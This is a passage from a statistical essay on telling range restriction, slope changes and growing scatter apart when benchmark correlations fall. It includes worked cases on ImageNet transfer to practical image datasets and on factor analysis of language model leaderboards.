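Here f(0.90) is 1.47, f(0.64) is about 0.75 and the standard error is 0.27, so z is about 2.6. If the two correlations were equal, a difference at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time. Many analysts would report a significant weakening of the link between A and B.

The test is right that the correlation has fallen. The mistake is to infer that the link has weakened, because a point on A is still worth a point on B, and models are no further from the line than before. Compare this with two real changes, in which the spread on A stays at 10 points:

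| | Early models | Only the spread on A shrinks | Only the slope falls | Only the scatter grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread on A | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Slope | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Residual scatter | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 12.1 |
| Correlation | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Fisher's z against the early models | | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

All three changes produce the same correlation and the same z, so no test based on the correlation alone can distinguish them. The correlation depends only on the ratio k = slope × spread on A / residual scatter, through r = k/√(1 + k²), and each change cuts k to 40% of its early value.

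Testing the slope and the scatter separately shows which of them has changed. The standard error of a slope is the residual scatter divided by the spread on A and by √(n − 1). When the slope falls from 1 to 0.4, the drop is 4.7 standard errors. When the scatter grows to 12.1, the ratio of the two residual variances is 6.25, and with 30 models per window, any ratio above about 2.1 is significant at the 5% level. The variance test is sensitive to outliers, so comparing the average absolute residuals is a useful check.

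When only the spread shrinks, both tests correctly find no change, but the test of the slope is weak. The standard error of the difference in slopes is 0.24, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.5, and the true late slope could be 0.6. Models that barely differ on A provide little information about how much scores on the other benchmark change with each point on A, so we may not be able to tell whether the slope has changed.

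### Undoing the restriction

The formula also works in reverse. R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* gives the correction as

R = (r × S/s) / √(1 − r² + r² × S²/s²),

where r and s are the correlation and the spread in the narrow group, S is the spread in the wide one and R is the corrected correlation. For the late models, this turns 0.64 back into 0.90. It makes the estimate less certain, however. If we treat the two spreads as exact, the 95% interval for the corrected figure is 0.69 to 0.96, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 for the early models.

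*Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter, uses real scores from people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two US college admission tests. The correlation between the tests is 0.66 in the full group, but only 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT. Their SAT scores have 51% of the full group's spread, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41 at that spread. Among those who also scored above 29 on the ACT, the correlation drops to 0.25. A table that includes only models with high scores on both benchmarks has the same problem, and correcting for selection on A alone won't solve it.

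According to Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, the correction is accurate only if the relation is a straight line with equal scatter along its length and selection depends on A alone. Frontier models rarely meet the second condition, since they enter the table because of their release date, developer or general strength. Hunter and colleagues call this indirect restriction and show that it makes the usual correction too small. They estimate that earlier reviews underestimated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25% for this reason. A corrected correlation that is still somewhat below the early one is therefore weak evidence that the relation has changed.

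### What measurement noise adds

Noise in A lowers the correlation in the same way as noise in B, so the earlier formula becomes

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Reliability falls when models become more alike, as in the earlier case where scores on B were bunched together. *Direct Selection* gives the reliability in the narrow group as 1 − (1 − reliability in the wide group)/u². With u = 0.4, a reliability of 0.95 in the wide group becomes 0.69 in the narrow group.

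Noise in A also makes the fitted line too flat, because the luck behind some high A scores doesn't carry over to B. The observed slope is the true slope times the reliability of A. Suppose we add the noise of a 500-question test to both benchmarks in the example where only the spread shrinks. From the first window to the second, the correlation then falls from 0.87 to 0.56 and the slope from 0.97 to 0.83, although the true slope is 1 in both. A small drop in the slope is therefore convincing only if it remains after we divide each window's slope by A's reliability in that window.

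The residual scatter, by contrast, hardly changes in this example, but it does increase if B becomes noisier. Suppose the 4.8 points of scatter include noise of 1.8 points from a 500-question version of B. Switching to a 100-question version raises that noise to 4 points and the total scatter to about 6, because the noise and the rest of the scatter add as squares.

Estimating reliability is harder if analysts chose the models by their A scores. Near the cut-off, weaker models are selected only if error raised their scores, while stronger ones can be selected even if error lowered theirs. This makes ability and error negatively correlated among the selected models (−0.47 in an example by Hunter and colleagues), so reliability in the usual sense no longer exists. In that case it is best to take the reliabilities from the wide group, correct for range restriction, and then correct for noise.

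### Letting the slope change with date

Splitting the models into two windows ignores their order within each window. A regression with an *interaction term* uses all the dates at once:

B = a + b × A + c × t + d × (A × t) + error,

where t is the release date in years since the start. The slope of B against A at date t is b + d × t. If b is 1.0 and d is −0.2, the slope falls to 0.4 after three years. The test is whether d differs from zero. This works well for gradual change, but it smooths out a sudden break.

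An interaction can also appear when one fixed curve describes all the models. In the earlier example, where every model's odds of a correct answer are four times as high on B as on A, the raw B score rises more slowly as the raw A score increases. If the older models have low A scores and the newer ones have high A scores, d will therefore be negative. Each additional point on A does now come with a smaller gain on B, but this is because the models have moved along the curve. A new model with a low A score would still have the same B score as an old model with that A score. The interaction disappears when both scores are converted to logits.

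If no scale straightens the curve, one can add an A² term to the regression. But when A rises closely with date, A² and A × t are nearly interchangeable, and the data may not be able to separate them. It then helps to compare old and new models with the same A scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does this to check for contamination, using two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. It regresses AIME scores on MATH-500 scores, both as logits, with an extra term for models released after the AIME questions came out. It keeps only the range of MATH-500 scores shared by models released before and after that date.

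Among the 90 models in that range, newer ones scored slightly higher on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The extra term shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Testing for a change in slope would require adding the product of that term and the MATH-500 score. The paper uses a similar product in another regression, where the estimated effect of model size on the best attainable scores on hard math problems rises from 0.25 to 0.76 between the earliest and latest dates.

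Regressing the absolute residuals on date tests whether scatter has grown, which none of these terms measures. A positive slope means that newer models tend to be further from the line.

### Looking for a break at an unknown date

If the date of a possible break is known in advance, such as the release of the first reasoning models, the *Chow test* compares one line for all the models with separate lines before and after that date:

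F = ((RSS − RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2) / ((RSS₁ + RSS₂)/(n − 4)).

RSS is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, and RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums around the two separate lines. A large F means that splitting the data improves the fit more than expected by chance. A shift of the whole line can produce a large F, as can a change in slope. The test assumes equal scatter on both sides of the split.

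If the date of the change is unknown, one can calculate F for every plausible date and take the largest. The threshold then has to be much higher, roughly double for a straight line, because testing many dates makes a large F more likely by chance. The R package *strucchange*, by Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, runs these tests with suitable thresholds.

The package also includes *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) tests. One version predicts each new model's B score from the models before it and adds up the prediction errors. As long as the relation is stable, positive and negative errors tend to cancel. Suppose new models start to fall 4 points below the old line on average. With a scatter of 4.8 points, a single shortfall of that size could easily be chance. After ten models, though, the sum is about −40, while random errors would give it a standard deviation of only about 15. Because we check the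 sum after every model, the threshold must be higher than for a single check.

A CUSUM, like an expanding window, includes all past errors, so it is slow to register a change near the end of the series. A *MOSUM*, or moving sum, adds up only the latest errors and shows recent shifts more clearly. Neither detects growing scatter well, because large positive and negative errors still cancel. Summing the squared errors prevents this cancellation.

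Other CUSUM methods test directly for a change in the correlation. *Change Point Analysis of Correlation in Non-stationary Time Series* (2018) points out that an earlier test of this kind assumes constant means and variances. Benchmark scores violate both assumptions because they rise over time and often bunch together. The paper develops tests with weaker requirements, but even a valid test can't show why the correlation changed, since range restriction would trigger it too.

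Running a CUSUM on the output of an expanding window is also a mistake. Krakauer did so and found a break in early 2024, with p = 0.004 from 10,000 random reorderings of the sequence. But as Krakauer acknowledges, successive values share all but one of their models. This overlap makes the sequence smooth, and almost any smooth sequence looks exceptional next to shuffled copies of itself. A better check keeps every model's date and A score, randomly reassigns the pooled fit's residuals among the models, and recalculates the whole sequence after each shuffle.

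### How many models a test needs

Suppose the correlation really falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The difference on Fisher's scale is 0.605, and the number of models needed in each window for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level is

n = 3 + 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84)/0.605)² ≈ 46.

| Models in each window | Chance of detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 42% |
| 30 | 60% |
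| 46 | 80% |

With fewer than 25 models in the late window, no number of early models brings the chance up to 80%. These figures also assume that the models are independent. If they come in families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 between the residuals within a family, the number of models needed per window rises from 46 to 115, by the formula given earlier for the effective number of observations.

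Testing the slope can take far fewer models. If the correlation falls to 0.7 because the slope drops from 1 to about 0.47, with the same spread and scatter, about 16 models per window are enough. If the spread on A also shrinks to 40% of its earlier value, the test needs about 50. Few pairs of benchmarks have that many recent models in common, so finding "no significant change" at the frontier will often mean only that there were too few models to detect one.

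### Reading the three numbers together

Other pairs of benchmarks can serve as a control. Perlitz and colleagues judge whether a benchmark's correlation with a reference is high by comparing it with other benchmarks' correlations with the same reference, and a similar comparison works for changes in correlation. If the correlation between A and B has fallen by 0.2, and most correlations among other benchmarks have fallen by a similar amount over the same windows, the likely cause is something they share, such as a narrower range of models.

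In the table below, "holds" means that the interval around the change excludes any drop or rise large enough to matter. If the interval is too wide to exclude such changes, none of the cells applies. The entries also apply only if the slopes have been corrected for noise in A and both benchmarks still separate the models.

| Slope | Residual scatter | If the correlation holds | If the correlation falls |
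| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds | Holds | No sign of weakening | The spread on A has shrunk; the link is unchanged |
| Holds | Grows | A wider spread on A is hiding the fact that A predicts single models less well | A predicts single models less well, but average gains on B are unchanged |
| Holds | Shrinks | The spread on A has shrunk; the link is tighter than before | The spread on A has shrunk even more than the scatter; the link is tighter than before |
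| Falls | Holds | Diminishing returns, hidden by a wider spread on A | Diminishing returns; check whether one fixed curve explains them |
| Falls | Grows | A wider spread on A is hiding both smaller gains and poorer prediction | Gains on B are smaller and harder to predict, the clearest case of a weaker link |
| Falls | Shrinks | B's scores are compressed, perhaps near a ceiling; refit on logit axes | Compression of B, with a narrower spread on A or a weaker link; refit on logit axes before deciding |

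## A worked case: image classification after ImageNet

ImageNet has the longest well-studied record of transfer. Top-1 accuracy rose from AlexNet's 56.5% in 2012 to more than 85% in the early 2020s, and researchers tested many of the same networks on other images. In this section, A is ImageNet. The choices of B start with ImageNet's own photographs and move further away, to wildlife cameras, X-rays and human judgments of similarity. Most of this evidence predates 2025. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mainly added more choices of B and an objection to how researchers picked some of the earlier ones.

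### New labels and new photographs

The closest possible benchmark to ImageNet uses the same photographs and changes only the labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the images have more than one plausible label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) scored networks against new human labels, called ReaL. Among the less accurate half of the networks, scores on the original and new labels had a strong linear relation with a slope of 0.86, but the relation was weaker among the more accurate half. Several networks agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did. The relation probably weakened because the original labels can no longer rank models well once the models are more accurate than the labels.

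For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues kept the classes and replaced the photographs. They collected new pictures uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals, paid workers to check them, and selected 10,000.

| Network | Original images | New images | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
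| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Drops this large can't be due to chance, since a 95% confidence interval on 10,000 images extends at most about one point either way. In top-5 accuracy, the best network fell from 96% to 90%, close to the 89% that won the 2013 ImageNet competition. Yet the ranking hardly changed. PNASNet went from first to third, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

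The fitted line for ImageNet is new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2, with a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope. For a similar test set built for CIFAR-10, the slope is 1.69. Recht and colleagues conclude that there are no diminishing returns. More accurate models also lose less accuracy on the new test sets, which they take as evidence against overfitting to the old test images.

The conclusion about returns holds, and the better argument for it is that the points follow one straight line, with no bend among the later networks. A slope above 1 is a weaker argument because the new images are harder, which gives the networks more room to improve on them. From AlexNet to PNASNet, the slope is 1.07 on raw axes but 0.91 on logit axes.

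In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt departed further from the original procedure. They rebuilt ImageNet from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, by searching only the captions. Networks trained on ImageNet did much worse on this new version. Shirali and Hardt attribute the drop to how ImageNet's makers chose pictures. They looked at the images themselves, which favored stereotypical examples of each class. But according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the networks' rankings again stayed stable.

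### Shifted images and the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how far this regularity extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbors and random forests to modern networks. They tested each on images like its training data and on images that differed from it, then plotted the two accuracies against each other on probit axes.

For 219 ImageNet models, the line accounts for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on Recht and colleagues' new images. A line also fits well for changes that matter in practice, with an R² of 0.984 for models trained on satellite photographs from 2002 to 2013 and tested on photographs from 2016 to 2018. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing a model's size, its settings, the length of its training or the number of training images moved it along the line but rarely off it.

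Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this could happen. Picture two classes as round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions. The new data multiply the distance between the clouds by α and the width of each cloud by γ, and also displace them in a random direction. For a linear classifier that does not depend on that direction,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

The error in this approximation shrinks as 1/√d. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the displacement barely affects any of the classifiers. If α/γ is 0.7, accuracies of 60%, 90% and 99% fall to about 57%, 82% and 95%.

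The crucial assumption is that the change in the data has nothing to do with what the classifiers rely on. When it fails, the line can fail too. Miller and colleagues found several exceptions:

- On CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, R² is only 0.44. It rises to 0.93 if the noise has the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images themselves.
- On tissue slides from a hospital that was absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals score anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.
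- On animal photographs from new camera locations, networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from networks trained from scratch.

Later papers found that the correlation can be negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report several real datasets on which models that do better on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. They also point out that researchers often keep only the models with the best scores on familiar data, so they never see the models that would reveal this trade-off. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to give the line a negative slope.

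A more basic objection concerns the choice of test sets. If most training pictures of cows show grass and most pictures of camels show sand, a model may learn to recognize the background, as an article from Stanford HAI explains. A test set in which cows still stand on grass won't expose this, however different its pictures are in other ways. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examine popular test sets of shifted data and conclude that the line is an artifact of test sets that leave such shortcuts intact.

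This limits what we can infer from Miller and colleagues' results, which are still correct for the shifts they measured. A straight line across a dozen convenient test sets is weak evidence about what happens under a shift that removes a shortcut the models depend on. That may be the shift that matters in medicine or wildlife monitoring.

### A dataset built to be different

Six key architectures of the ImageNet era also rank in the same order on *ImageNot*, a dataset that Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt designed to differ from ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt found that the architectures improve on one another by similar relative amounts on both datasets, too. If the order on ImageNot were random, it would match the ImageNet order with a probability of only 1 in 720.

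But six landmark networks are a small and widely spaced sample. They show that the big steps in architecture carried over, which is closer to algorithm transfer than to transfer of progress across all models. They leave open whether a network that beats a close rival by one point on ImageNet would also beat it on the new data. ImageNot's images also come from the web, like ImageNet's.

### Six practical tasks

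The earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.96 after fine-tuning, used 12 datasets of images from the web. For *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt instead chose six datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose, four of them from competitions on the website Kaggle. They fine-tuned 19 networks released between 2012 and 2022 on each dataset, trying many combinations of optimizer, learning rate and weight decay.

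The competition scores helped show whether accuracy on a dataset had levelled off because there was little room left to improve. A mediocre ImageNet network already reaches 99% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so flat accuracy there is not evidence about whether ImageNet progress transfers. If competitors score well above the level where accuracy flattened, however, there is still room to improve, and gains on ImageNet are not producing that improvement.

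The slopes and correlations below cover only the 14 networks that score above 70% on ImageNet. Every metric is on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column includes two newer networks that Fang and colleagues added in the published version.

| Dataset | Task | Test images | Slope | Correlation | Slope with two more networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCT-20 | Animals in camera-trap photographs | 15,215 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
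| APTOS | Severity of diabetic eye disease | 732 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Human Protein Atlas | Proteins in microscope images | 5,664 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Melanoma | Skin cancer in photographs of lesions | 11,592 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Cassava | Leaf diseases of the cassava plant | 4,279 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 5,400 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

These near-zero slopes don't all mean the same thing. EuroSAT provides no evidence for or against transfer because it is saturated. Its five best networks score between 99.17% and 99.28%, and R for the first and fifth is about 0.65, far below the 2.7 needed to separate them.

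The eye-disease dataset is the best case of a real plateau, because there was still room to improve and a better ImageNet architecture didn't help. Its metric is quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with doctors' grades and penalizes large disagreements most. The researchers trained some networks with more data, larger images and more *augmentation* (random changes to the training images, such as rotations), then submitted them to the competition. These networks scored at least 0.03 higher than the original ones. With these changes, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the much deeper ResNet-152 only 0.890, while the winning entry had 0.936.

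On cassava leaves, the competition's winner reported 89.5% for EfficientNet B4 and 89.4% for the much smaller MobileNet, but 91.3% for a combination of several networks. On melanoma, the trend is stronger with plain accuracy than with the metric Fang and colleagues used, which measures how well a network ranks malignant lesions above benign ones. Their metric is appropriate because only 8.8% of the lesions are malignant.

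The protein images look least like ImageNet but have the steepest slope. On CCT-20, CLIP, a bigger network trained on images and text from the web, reached 83.4% with extra augmentation, while the best of the 19 reached 78.5%. Fang and colleagues treat CCT-20 as an exception to their main finding because even very recent ImageNet models help there.

Something other than the source of the images could explain the contrast with the earlier study, but the training procedure is an unlikely cause because Fang and colleagues reproduced the strong correlation between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with their own setup. A small number of classes doesn't explain the contrast either, since CIFAR-10 also has only ten. Nor do the size of the training sets or the number of parameters in the networks.

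### Slope, scatter and range on the camera traps

Fang and colleagues published every score, so we can apply the tests from the previous section to CCT-20. Both benchmarks still separate the networks. A score of 74% on CCT-20 has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and R for the top five networks there is 7.9.

| | All 19 networks | The 14 above 70% on ImageNet | The 9 from 2012–2016 | The 10 from 2017–2022 |
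| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread on ImageNet | 8.1 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| Slope | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Residual scatter | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Correlation | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The correlation drops sharply from the first column to the second. Much of this drop is due to range restriction. The spread of ImageNet scores in the second column is 48% of the spread in the full group, and the range-restriction formula then predicts a correlation of 0.52 even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. The observed correlation of 0.17 is lower still, but with only 14 networks its 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.64, which includes 0.52.

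The networks above 70% lie about as close to their fitted line as the full group does to its own. The slope drops from 0.39 to 0.11, but the lower estimate has a standard error of 0.18 and a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.51, so these 14 networks are compatible with both a complete plateau and no flattening at all. Adding two newer networks raised the slope to 0.28.

This is also hard to read as a change over time, because a cut at 70% divides the networks by accuracy rather than by date. Four of the five networks below the cut are small ones from 2016 to 2019. They are newer than the two VGG networks above it, which are from 2014.

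The last two columns split the same 19 networks into those released through 2016 and those released later. The slope is 0.40 for the older group and 0.44 for the newer one, which also has a slightly higher correlation and slightly less scatter. Adding the six extra networks from the published version, all released since 2018, lowers the newer group's slope to 0.40. These results show no sign that the link between ImageNet and CCT-20 weakened over the decade.

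The line may have shifted downward, though. At the same ImageNet accuracy, the newer networks score about 2.3 points lower on CCT-20 than the older ones, with a standard error of 1.1. Including the six extra networks reduces the gap to 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.0, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

A few networks strongly influence all of these results. Removing AlexNet and SqueezeNet changes the older group's slope from 0.40 to −0.46, because the VGG networks do unusually well on animals for their ImageNet scores. The seven newer networks above 70% have a slope of 0.65, so the nearly flat line above 70% combines a downward trend among older networks with an upward trend among newer ones. Several of the networks also belong to the same families, so these standard errors understate the true uncertainty.

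### X-rays and biology

Chest X-rays resemble everyday photographs less than most of these images do. In *CheXtransfer*, Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 16 networks twice each on CheXpert's 224,316 X-rays, once starting from ImageNet weights and once from random ones. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks an X-ray with a given finding above one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

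Starting from ImageNet weights raised the AUC by about 0.016 on average, with larger gains for smaller networks. But the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and AUC was 0.06 with those weights and 0.08 without them.

The figure of 0.06 is weak evidence because CheXpert hardly separates the pretrained networks, whose scores run from 0.853 to 0.866. Ke and colleagues give an interval for the difference between two of the networks trained from scratch, which implies a standard error of about 0.005. With errors of that size, the scores of 16 equally good networks would typically span about 0.013, as the pretrained networks' scores do.

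The comparison without pretraining is a better test because those networks range from 0.814 to 0.866, a difference far larger than the noise. ImageNet accuracy still doesn't predict which ones do well, but with only 16 networks, a moderate correlation of up to about 0.55 remains possible.

In the same comparison, the older ResNet, DenseNet and Inception networks typically beat EfficientNet and MobileNet on X-rays. The latter two were designed with the help of an automated search that optimized ImageNet accuracy. Ke and colleagues suspect this is because the search fitted them too closely to everyday photographs. But size could also be part of the explanation, because larger networks tended to do better without pretraining (a rank correlation of 0.79), and several of the networks designed this way are small.

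*BioBench* extends this work to 2025 with nine biological tasks. Its rank correlation with ImageNet falls from 0.55 to 0.42 above 75% accuracy. But the 95% interval for the second figure (0.15 to 0.65) contains the whole interval for the first (0.45 to 0.64), so the data don't establish that the relation weakens above that level. Another passage in the paper reports the decline as 0.82 to 0.55.

Some of the tasks also separate the models poorly. Among the best models from each of 11 families, scores on plankton range from 2.1 to 4.2, and random guessing gets 2.1. Telling individual beluga whales apart is almost as hard, with scores from 1.7 to 9.2. Such tasks add noise to the average and lower its correlation with anything else.

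The evidence is clearer that ImageNet accuracy fails to capture something specific to biology. BioCLIP 2, a model specialized in living things, averages 41.7 on the nine biological tasks with an ImageNet accuracy of 80.0%. DINOv2, a general model, has the same average with an ImageNet accuracy of 86.7%. Yet SigLIP 2 has both the highest ImageNet accuracy on the list and the highest average on these tasks, at 43.5.

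### Human vision and the brain

In all the tasks so far, a network classifies images. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) instead tested whether networks' measures of image similarity match people's judgments, in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* Their benchmark B is BAPPS, a dataset in which people look at a small image patch and two distorted copies, and choose the copy that looks closer to the original. The network's choice is the copy that produces internal features closer to those of the original. Its Perceptual Score is the average percentage of people who agree with its choice.

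An untrained network scores 64.3. The maximum is 73.9, because people disagree with one another. Here are some networks in between, with ImageNet accuracy measured on small images of 64 × 64 pixels:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Perceptual Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-6 | Between 20% and 40% | 69.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.0% | 68.5 |
| EfficientNet B5 | 66.3% | 67.2 |

As classifiers become more accurate, they measure image similarity better up to a certain accuracy, then worse. This reversal is real rather than an effect of range restriction, which can weaken a positive correlation but can't by itself make it negative.

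Kumar and colleagues also varied single properties of the networks, training 722 in all. The score rose and then fell as they increased depth, width or the number of training steps, and weight decay produced the same trade-off. This is stronger evidence than a scatter plot of published networks, which differ in many ways at once. Some shallow ResNets stopped early in training reached 70.2, as good as earlier networks trained directly on human judgments of similarity. They tested several explanations, including sensitivity to distortions and reliance on fine detail, but the cause remains unclear.

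*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) notes that some artificial networks trained only to classify images, without any brain data, are the most accurate models of the brain pathway that primates use to recognize objects. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Martin Schrimpf and others, in which networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at predicting recordings from primate brains. The correlation was weaker among the most accurate networks. Comparing networks within a narrow range of accuracy would also weaken the correlation, so we can't tell whether the relation leveled off without knowing the slope and the scatter.

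### What ImageNet gains did and did not predict

ImageNet gains predicted very well how models would rank on new photographs of familiar objects and how much further they would improve, although scores on those photographs were lower. They also predicted which landmark architectures would do best on another large web dataset. They were much less useful to a doctor or biologist choosing among good networks, and for perceptual similarity, higher ImageNet accuracy went with worse results. Where results on scientific images did not improve with ImageNet accuracy, only some of the cases are real failures of transfer, and others come from saturated tests, narrow ranges or samples too small to settle the question.

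A dataset's distance from ImageNet is also a poor guide to how well progress on ImageNet transfers to it. Fang and colleagues measured this distance by comparing the features that a trained network extracts from each dataset and from ImageNet. Their six practical datasets are at distances of 152 to 231 and the 12 web datasets at 40 to 183, so the two groups overlap. The protein images are the furthest away, at 231, yet have the steepest slope of the six. The cassava leaf images have almost no slope, although they are closer to ImageNet than one of the web datasets, a collection of aircraft photographs.

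A network's performance on other datasets also depends on how it achieved its ImageNet score. Switching ViT-B/16's pretraining data to CLIP's web images and text raised its ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points and its CCT-20 accuracy by 5.7. The slope of 0.39 across the 19 networks predicts a CCT-20 gain of only 0.6 points. The same change made ResNet-50 worse on ImageNet and melanoma but slightly better on CCT-20.

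The practical datasets predict one another better than ImageNet predicts them. CCT-20 has a rank correlation of 0.58 with ImageNet but 0.93 with the average of the other five practical datasets. For eye disease, the correlations are 0.30 and 0.70. The average predicts better than ImageNet alone for every dataset except EuroSAT, which is saturated. Someone choosing a network for a new scientific task would therefore do better to compare candidates' results on a few other scientific tasks than to pick the leader on ImageNet.

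## A worked case: language model leaderboards

Language models have dozens of benchmarks and no dominant one, unlike image classification, where researchers could test how far gains on ImageNet carried over to other benchmarks. Twelve benchmarks make 66 pairs, and testing each pair separately at the 5% level would find about three "weakened" links by chance. Most studies therefore analyze all the benchmarks together, measuring how much of the variation in scores lies along a single dimension. Some also check whether that share is falling, which would mean that a gain on one benchmark has generally become a worse guide to gains on another.

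### From pairs of benchmarks to a general factor

The analysis starts with a *correlation matrix*, a square table of the correlations between every pair of benchmarks. Here is one for three invented benchmarks.

| | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Science | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Coding | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

Suppose we standardize the scores, so that each benchmark has a variance of 1 and the total variance is 3. A *principal component* is a weighted sum of the scores, and the leading component has the weights that capture the most variance. In this case they are 3 for mathematics, 3 for science and 2 for coding. The variance of that sum is

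9 + 9 + 4 + 2 × (9 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3) = 41.8.

Dividing by the sum of the squared weights, 22, gives 1.9, the component's *eigenvalue*. The leading component therefore accounts for 1.9 out of 3, or 63%, of the variation. All its weights are positive, so it measures overall strength. The second component contrasts coding with mathematics and science (weights 1, 1 and −3, eigenvalue 0.8), and the third contrasts mathematics with science (weights 1, −1 and 0, eigenvalue 0.3).

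If every pair of the k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the leading eigenvalue is 1 + (k − 1)r. The leading component's share of the variance is therefore nearly a restatement of the average correlation, and range restriction or noise will lower both in the same way.

*Factor analysis* separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation peculiar to each one, whereas a principal component mixes the two. Suppose a single *general factor* produces all three correlations. Each benchmark then has a *loading*, its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.36 reproduce the correlations in the table. Their squares add up to 1.53, so the factor accounts for 51% of the total variance, compared with 63% for the principal component. Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations,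 so testing whether one factor is enough requires at least four benchmarks.

The *effective dimension* condenses all the eigenvalues λ into one number:

d = k² / Σλ² = 9 / (1.9² + 0.8² + 0.3²) = 2.07.

It would be 1 if the three benchmarks correlated perfectly and 3 if they were uncorrelated. It cannot exceed 1 divided by the square of the leading component's share, so readers can check published figures against that limit.

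Even unrelated benchmarks show some correlation in a small sample, so the leading eigenvalue is always above 1. *Parallel analysis* estimates how far above:

1. Shuffle each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys any relation between benchmarks.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled table.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Keep a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the shuffled eigenvalues at the same position in the ranking.

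With five benchmarks and 19 models, Krakauer found that the leading eigenvalue has to exceed 2.06.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So a coding test predicts the ranking on a mathematics test almost as well as the ranking on another coding test. Zhu found a similar average correlation, 0.79, among 12 benchmarks on one leaderboard, and every pair correlated positively.

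It is unclear how much of this reflects the passage of time, given Epoch AI's warning that models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test. A median over benchmarks with such wide date ranges is weak evidence about two models released in the same month.

Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 reasoning tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between tasks. After Kearns removed the part of each task's scores that parameter count predicted, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and the leading eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total. About three-quarters of the correlation remains among models of equal size.

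Kearns also fitted factor models to the same data, and these show how much the scale of the scores matters. With raw scores, one factor held 72% of the shared variance. After a logit transformation, the largest factors held 41%, 37% and 14%. The thesis credits a model that includes size with removing the dominant factor, but the logit model without size gives nearly the same split. Most of the change must therefore come from the transformation. (Zhu set the 15-point threshold mentioned earlier after misreading these figures as the effect of removing scale, and acknowledges the mistake.)

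Correlations can change sign from one group of models to another. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examines the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where scores on MATH and on MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning puzzles, have a rank correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models. In a subset of 188 better-known models, the correlation is −0.64, and adjusting for model size hardly changes it.

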